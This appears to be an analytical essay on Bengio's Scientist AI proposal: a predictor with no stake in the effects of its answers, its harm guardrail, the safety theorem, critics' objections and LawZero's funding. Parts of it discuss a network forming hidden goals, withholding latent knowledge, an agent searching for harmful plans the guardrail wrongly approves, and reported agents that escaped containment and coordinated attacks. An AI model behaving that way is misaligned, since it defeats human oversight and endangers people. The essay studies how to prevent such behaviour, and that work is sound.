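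In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build the system. In July 2026 Bengio, Richardson and colleagues gave a formal argument, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if certain assumptions hold. They call a predictor "disinterested" if it has no stake in the effects of its answers.

### Separating claims from facts

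Scientist AI would learn from roughly the same text as a language model, but a program would first sort every record into one of two kinds. Direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven theorems would count as facts. Everything else would be a "communication act", a record of who said something, where and when. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a claim that global temperatures will rise by at least 1.5°C by 2035. The data would treat as fact only that a particular source made the claim, and the predictor would have to estimate how likely the claim is to be true.

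Suppose the predictor starts by giving a new drug a 10 per cent chance of working. The manufacturer says that it works, which it would say 95 per cent of the time if the drug worked and 80 per cent of the time if it didn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability rises only to about 12 per cent. An independent trial that would report success 80 per cent of the time for a working drug, and 5 per cent of the time for a useless one, would have raised it from 10 to 64 per cent. A thousand websites repeating the manufacturer's press release would add almost nothing, because they all have the same source.

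The probabilities that result from taking every record into account in this way are called the Bayesian posterior. In symbols,

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

where y is the statement in question, x is the context, D_n is the set of n records, and P_0 is the prior, meaning the probabilities before seeing any data. The prior should be broad, for instance by favouring explanations with short descriptions. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for statements about the whole world, so engineers would train a neural network to approximate it. The network's training penalty would be zero only if all its answers matched the posterior.

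Another trained part, the Explainer, generates unobserved statements that might account for a record, and the network gives each a probability. If someone has claimed X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among the candidates. In politics or psychology, where nearly all the data are claims, this makes the network estimate how likely the claim itself is to be true.

When Wiblin asked on the 80,000 Hours podcast whether the system could do without the verified facts, Bengio said it couldn't. The theorems and program outputs teach the network how to write a statement of fact, so people can later use the same form to ask about politics. But the network might learn that "X is true" means one thing for theorems and something like "most experts would say X" for politics. Bengio expects the system to fail more safely, by giving uncertain answers where it lacks evidence. The formatting doesn't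 guarantee this, and his paper treats it as an assumption to test experimentally.

Bengio also told Wiblin that current language models would say the Earth is flat if their training text repeated it often enough. Wiblin pointed out that the models mostly reject conspiracy theories. Bengio agreed, but said they still absorb biases that most people share. If so, the new format would help most with widespread errors, which are also the hardest for the people building it to notice.

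### No reward for consequences

The design's central rule is that training must never reward or select a predictor for the effects its answers would have. The data are fixed before training starts, so the predictor can't improve its score by making the world easier to predict. It may still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers.

The rule also restricts the people who run the system. If a company used two versions for a year and kept the one with the better forecasting record, it would break the rule, because that version's forecasts might have come true by influencing events. Bengio and colleagues would instead choose between versions by how well they fit the fixed data, and save new observations for training the next version. Companies may find this hard to accept, since customers would ask to see a record of successful forecasts.

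They also define the rule mathematically, as a symmetry. If two sets of future outcomes are interchangeable given the past and the prior, training must treat them alike. In their example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the chance of moving up equals whatever chance the predictor announces, as long as that is between 1/4 and 3/4. A predictor could steer the number to +5 by announcing a high chance of a rise whenever the number is below 5 and a low chance whenever it is above, and every forecast would be accurate. The symmetry rules this out, because a predictor that treats up and down alike can't favour +5 over −5.

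It could still steer the number to zero, which is its own mirror image, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. They also say that the strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist, which they don't analyse. A world in which people stay in control is not the mirror image of one in which they don't, so it is unclear how much the mathematical rule excludes in the cases people worry about. The informal rule against rewarding consequences seems to provide more of the protection.

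Separate code that people can inspect handles any task besides prediction, such as searching a database. The same code runs a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, it uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm with and without the answer, and it withholds the answer if the log-odds of harm rise by a set amount. For example, if an answer raises the chance of harm from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, the odds roughly double and the log-odds rise by about 0.69, so a threshold of 0.5 would block the answer.

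### The bound

Any real network will differ somewhat from the posterior, and some of the differences could be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harm above a chosen limit, compared with releasing no answers at all. They sort all possible predictors into bands, so that those in the same band have about the same training penalty. Their theorem is

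probability that training yields a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. C_bad is an upper limit on how much training can multiply that fraction within a band. If at most one predictor in a million is dangerous at the start, and training multiplies that fraction by no more than 100, the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in 10,000.

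The proof is short. In every band, the dangerous fraction after training is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average over all bands can't be higher. Bengio and colleagues call the theorem "algebraic" once the reader grants that C_bad exists. The case for safety therefore depends on their reasons for thinking that C_bad and R_shell are small.

They expect R_shell to be small because serious harm usually takes many errors that fit together. In their example, the predictor is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and to harm 100 users, it would have to approve 100 damaging messages to each. If 1 per cent of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is 10^−20,000. They say this figure is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

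### Twenty errors with one cause

A smaller example shows why independence matters. Suppose a disaster happens only if the predictor approves twenty harmful messages, and it has a 10 per cent chance of approving each one.

| Source of the errors | Chance of any one error | Chance of all twenty |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty independent causes | 10% | 10^−20 |
| One shared misconception | 10% | 10% |

The misconception might be that a message with a kind tone is safe. A predictor with this misconception approves all twenty messages, and one without it approves none. Testing the messages one at a time would give the same error rate in both rows of the table, although the risk of disaster differs by a factor of 10^19.

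If a tenth of the predictors in some band have the misconception before training, then R_shell is at least 0.1 and the bound is nearly useless. If random networks almost never have it but a tenth of trained ones do, R_shell could still be 10^−20, but C_bad would have to be at least 10^19. The second case is easier to imagine because random networks don't represent tone, while training favors learning it, since kind messages usually are harmless and networks that use this pattern predict better.

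Training could produce a dangerous predictor even if nobody rewards the network for the consequences of its predictions. Bengio and colleagues argue that without such a reward, training could favour dangerous predictors only through accidental correlations. That may be right, but such correlations are common in machine learning. Yudkowsky's smile classifier also learned a shortcut that worked on its training examples.

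The paper reasonably answers that the shortcut makes the network wrong about the harmful messages, and it requires training to give real weight to questions about harm. Enough training should then correct the error. The paper also shows that in the limit of training, the predictor becomes as safe as the posterior itself. But developers always stop before the limit, and the theorem is supposed to cover the imperfect networks they would have at that point. An appendix concedes that the rarity of dangerous predictors "can collapse" if the dangerous errors add very little to the training penalty.

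Bengio put the case more confidently to Wiblin. He said the system would be protected against anything that a random network could achieve only by incredible luck, and asked, "What evil can come from a randomly initialised neural net?" Presumably very little can, but a random network can't write a paragraph of English either, and training reliably produces networks that can. The rarity of an ability or habit among random networks therefore protects people only if training wouldn't tend to produce it.

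Ignorance can also be a shared cause. An untrained network might put the chance of harm at 50 per cent whether the chatbot sends a message or stays silent. A guardrail that blocks only increases in risk would then approve everything, while one that blocks any risk above 1 per cent would approve nothing. The paper's formal guardrail blocks only increases, but the paper's argument that untrained networks lean towards caution assumes a fixed limit on risk. Nobody would deliberately use an untrained guardrail, but the example shows that dangerous errors need not be rare or elaborate.

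### What the theorem leaves out

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that much remains to be done. They specify what the sorting of text must achieve but give no finished algorithm for it, and they list properties of the training objective without settling on a complete one. Yudkowsky's neutral judge would have more to examine here than in Karnofsky's tool or Loosemore's swarm, because the judge could now name the assumption that fails, but would still have no program to run.

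The theorem doesn't cover people who misuse an honest predictor. It also doesn't cover honest mistakes, because the paper measures danger by the posterior's own estimate of harm. A predictor trained on everything people knew in 1935 would probably have approved the new CFC refrigerants, since nobody discovered the threat to the ozone layer until the 1970s, but it would not count as dangerous under the paper's definition.

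Small risks could also accumulate. If each of 100 answers raises the odds of harm by 1 per cent, and the effects multiply, the odds become about 2.7 times as high, though no single answer looks alarming. Bengio and colleagues say that designers must check or assume that the combined increase stays within the limit. They do not cover agents built on the predictor or groups of interacting predictors.

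Someone also has to define harm for the guardrail. Scientist AI's proponents say that a definition able to withstand optimisation would "arguably already solve the alignment problem". They think a rougher one is enough here, because only the guardrail uses it and nobody trains the network to cause or prevent the harm. That seems fair for a predictor that answers questions, but it is less reassuring for an agent that searches for actions the guardrail will accept.

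LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, says there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". The argument does not support a claim this broad. A more accurate answer about how to make a pathogen would be less safe to give to a malicious user, and only the guardrail would block it.

### Hidden goals, unspoken knowledge and self-fulfilling answers

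Bengio and colleagues also answer several objections to the design. One is that the network might develop its own goal during training, even though nobody rewarded it for having one. They reply that the network could act on such a goal only by making a coordinated set of errors, that such sets are rare, and that every error reduces its accuracy. The network also keeps no memory from one question to the next, which makes a long scheme harder to carry out.

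The drop in accuracy may be tiny. If questions about harm get 1 per cent of the weight in training, spread evenly over a billion questions, then twenty of them get two parts in ten billion of the total. A network that answered those twenty wrongly but was honest everywhere else would hardly be penalised, so the reply depends almost entirely on such networks being rare and on training not favouring them.

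Another objection is that a network may know things that its answers don't reflect. AI safety researchers call the task of getting at such knowledge "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK). The paper offers a partial solution. The Explainer has to write its intermediate steps as ordinary sentences, which a person can read. The network gives each sentence a probability, and training penalises sets of probabilities that contradict each other. The paper acknowledges that any beliefs the network can't put into sentences could stay hidden. In a conference talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie. This would be enough for a guardrail if withheld knowledge showed up as uncertainty, because a cautious guardrail can reject uncertain cases.

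For self-fulfilling predictions, the surrounding code queries the predictor about what would happen if a particular answer were released, then looks for an answer that would still be accurate after its release. If there are several, the code chooses by criteria that people have written down, such as the lowest risk of harm. In the earlier example of the bank, it could output a 10 per cent chance of a run instead of an equally accurate 90 per cent. This is an improvement on leaving the choice to the network.

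In a harder example from the interview, Bengio imagines voters who trust the AI so much that whichever candidate it names will win. If neither candidate seems more harmful, a rule about harm doesn't determine which one to name, and whoever writes the next rule decides the election. Refusing to answer would surely be better, and the design allows it.

### How to test it

Bengio and colleagues propose giving the network pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about a fact or about somebody's claim. They would also check that its answers stay consistent under translation and rewording, and that it doesn't accept contradictory statements. These tests would help show whether "X is true" keeps its meaning outside mathematics and computing.

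The paper suggests testing the bound by training many networks from different random starting points and searching for dangerous ones with similar training penalties. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it. If researchers drew a million networks at random and found no dangerous ones, they could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the dangerous fraction was below about 3 in a million, which is far above 10^−20. They would also hardly ever draw a network that predicted well, which is the kind people would use. The paper suggests using methods from statistical physics to find them.

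A shared cause is easier to detect. If two errors each occur in 10 per cent of trained networks, both should occur in about 1 per cent of networks when their causes are independent, or about two in two hundred training runs. If they always share a cause, both will occur in 10 per cent, or about twenty. Counting these networks would show whether the argument from many independent errors is roughly right, though it wouldn't establish the value of C_bad.

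In the interview, Bengio described two experiments on honesty. One would train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. The other would continue training a larger existing model with the new data and objective, and track whether deception falls during training. The second experiment would be much cheaper but would lose the mathematical guarantee. His team had already had trouble measuring ability, because the benchmark scores of most openly available models dropped after a little further training on any data. He took this as a sign that the models had overfitted the benchmarks.

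LawZero planned to release the text-sorting program and build a small guardrail in the following months. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the system as one that Mila, the Montreal research institute where Bengio works, "is building".

### Would agents outcompete it?

When the February 2025 paper appeared, one reader on LessWrong complained that it drew too sharp a line between agents and other systems. The reader argued that an AI trained only to classify chess moves by quality would become a player as soon as somebody treated its outputs as moves. A defender of the proposal replied that training methods lie on a spectrum. A system trained for years on a company's share price, at one end, would almost certainly become a powerful agent, but this is much less likely at the other end, where a system's score depends directly on its answers and not on their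 effects.

The critic accepted the idea of a spectrum but still expected the safeguards to fail at superhuman ability. Another reader pointed out that a training method that discourages agency may need far more computing power to reach a given ability, which might bring agency back. Nobody in the discussion knew how to calculate the net effect. As Tallinn had told Karnofsky in 2011, a short program can turn a system that is good at evaluating actions into an agent. The chess example demonstrates this, but it doesn't show that the original system would mislead its users.

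*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a LessWrong post, argued that the predictor would be unsafe and uncompetitive. If asked how to cure cancer, it might describe a plan that includes building an agent, a problem Armstrong had already raised about tools. Bengio's guardrail would add some protection by assessing the effects of releasing the plan, but it could block only the dangers that the predictor foresaw.

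The contributor also argued that a system can't discover causes without acting. If people who take a vitamin live longer, the vitamin may help them, or healthier people may be more likely to take it, and more data of the same kind won't settle which. A reader answered that some causal assumptions are easy to obtain, such as that causes come before their effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The predictor could also use the results of other people's experiments, such as a published trial of the vitamin. The objection is stronger for new science, where somebody has to choose and perform the next experiment.

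Bengio told Wiblin that a good predictor can also help choose experiments. When two theories are equally likely, an experiment yields one bit of information if they predict opposite results and none if they predict the same result. An agent built on the predictor could pick the most informative experiments, while the guardrail rejected harmful ones.

After the interview, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum worried mainly that a predictor could do less than an AI that acts on its own. In the reader's example, an army whose superintelligent AI says where to aim fights an army whose AI holds the gun and shoots. The second army has an obvious advantage, as would a business run entirely by AI over one that only asks an AI for advice. This is Gwern's argument that people are the slowest part, and making the predictor more accurate wouldn't remove this disadvantage.

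Another participant thought Scientist AI would make more sense after a global ban on superintelligence. The first reader described the hope that people could ask a slightly superhuman predictor whether their plan for making AI safe would fail, and it might give a probability of 88.5 per cent. The other participant expected a few sensible people to listen, many not to ask, and others to go ahead for fear that reckless people would build superintelligence first. An honest warning would not help if the people who received it felt unable to stop.

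Bengio argues that his method would be competitive because it changes less than people assume. It would use the same kinds of neural network, much the same raw data and most of the same training techniques, so he doesn't expect the cost of training to differ much. He thinks the system might even be more capable, because a model that learns causes should perform better when circumstances change. Wiblin doubted this, since companies would presumably be investing in the method if it were better. Bengio replied that he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that companies were too preoccupied with their rivals to consider a different method. Companies have been able to read the mathematics since July, so whether they show interest is now somewhat better evidence of the method's promise than it was then.

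He also mentioned uses that don't require an agent. A company could put the predictor between an existing agent and the outside world, where it would reject actions likely to do harm. Wiblin estimated that a monitor as capable as the agent would roughly double the computing power needed, and Bengio agreed, though he thought a specialised guardrail might need less. Banks and other cautious customers might be the first to pay for it. This is the most convincing part of the commercial case, because a company could add the guardrail without giving up the agent it already sells.

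### From predictor to agent

Bengio told Wiblin that, besides using the predictor as a guardrail that rates actions, he wants to train it to choose actions that meet a user's goal and a safety goal. It would learn from records of past actions by people and machines, without reinforcement learning, which he once called "evil" on a slide for researchers in that field.

As with the critic in LeCun's planner, a search for good plans may turn up harmful ones that the guardrail wrongly approves. If the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000, an agent that considers a million harmful plans will find about 100 that pass. If the guardrail then rejects 99 of these because the predictor's estimates of harm are uncertain, one is left, and the agent may choose it if it scores well on the user's goal. Bengio accepts that no guardrail could stop a fully adversarial agent, and he called that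 case "hopeless". He would therefore train the agent and the guardrail together, as one network, and discourage the network from optimising hard wherever its estimates of harm are uncertain.

That should remove the incentive to defeat the guardrail. But it works only where the network can detect that its judgement is unreliable, and using one network for both jobs gives the agent and the guardrail the same blind spots. For example, a network that classifies kind messages as harmless will propose them and then approve them. Wiblin had liked the idea of using the predictor as a monitor partly because it would be an independent judge, built differently from the agent it watched, and the combined design loses that advantage.

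The July paper's guarantee doesn't cover such agents. Bengio told Wiblin that he could reuse the same kind of mathematics for them, and LawZero says it is working on this. Until he publishes the result, his claim that the method can give businesses safe agents has much less support than his claim about the predictor. He expected the agent to take years, and Wiblin noted critics' concern that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter because frontier AI is advancing so fast.

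### Money and politics

LawZero began with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). Its donors included Open Philanthropy and Tallinn, who had debated tool AI with Karnofsky in 2011. By April 2026, Bengio put total philanthropic funding at about $35 million. He was negotiating with several governments and expected to have hundreds of millions soon. He thought this would pay for a proof of concept, but that training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions.

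The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* reports that the Canadian government has promised support, although LawZero couldn't yet say how much it wanted, and that the Gates Foundation has made a major grant. The July paper also acknowledges support from ARIA, a British government research agency. This backing is unusual for an unbuilt design, and it will pay for experiments that nobody ran on Karnofsky's tool or Hibbard's loving machine. The backing is weak evidence that the design works, because Bengio is one of the most famous scientists in the field and several of the donors were already worried about AI.

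Bengio hopes that the design will also change policy. He argues that governments hesitate to regulate because they fear falling behind, and that they would find it easier to demand safety if somebody had shown that a safe system could compete. He would like a coalition of countries to fund such a system together, under a treaty that forbids them to use it to dominate others. He also urged companies not to let AI systems they can't trust design the next generation. In September 2026, after several incidents in which agents had escaped containment and coordinated attacks, he returned to the causes of such behaviour in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*

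The work has changed Bengio's view of the risks. He told Wiblin that a worldwide dictatorship built with AI now seemed to him probably more likely than an accidental loss of control, because he could see a technical way to prevent the accident. He now spends much of his time on the political problem. If C_bad turns out to be large, it was too soon for him to become less worried about losing control.
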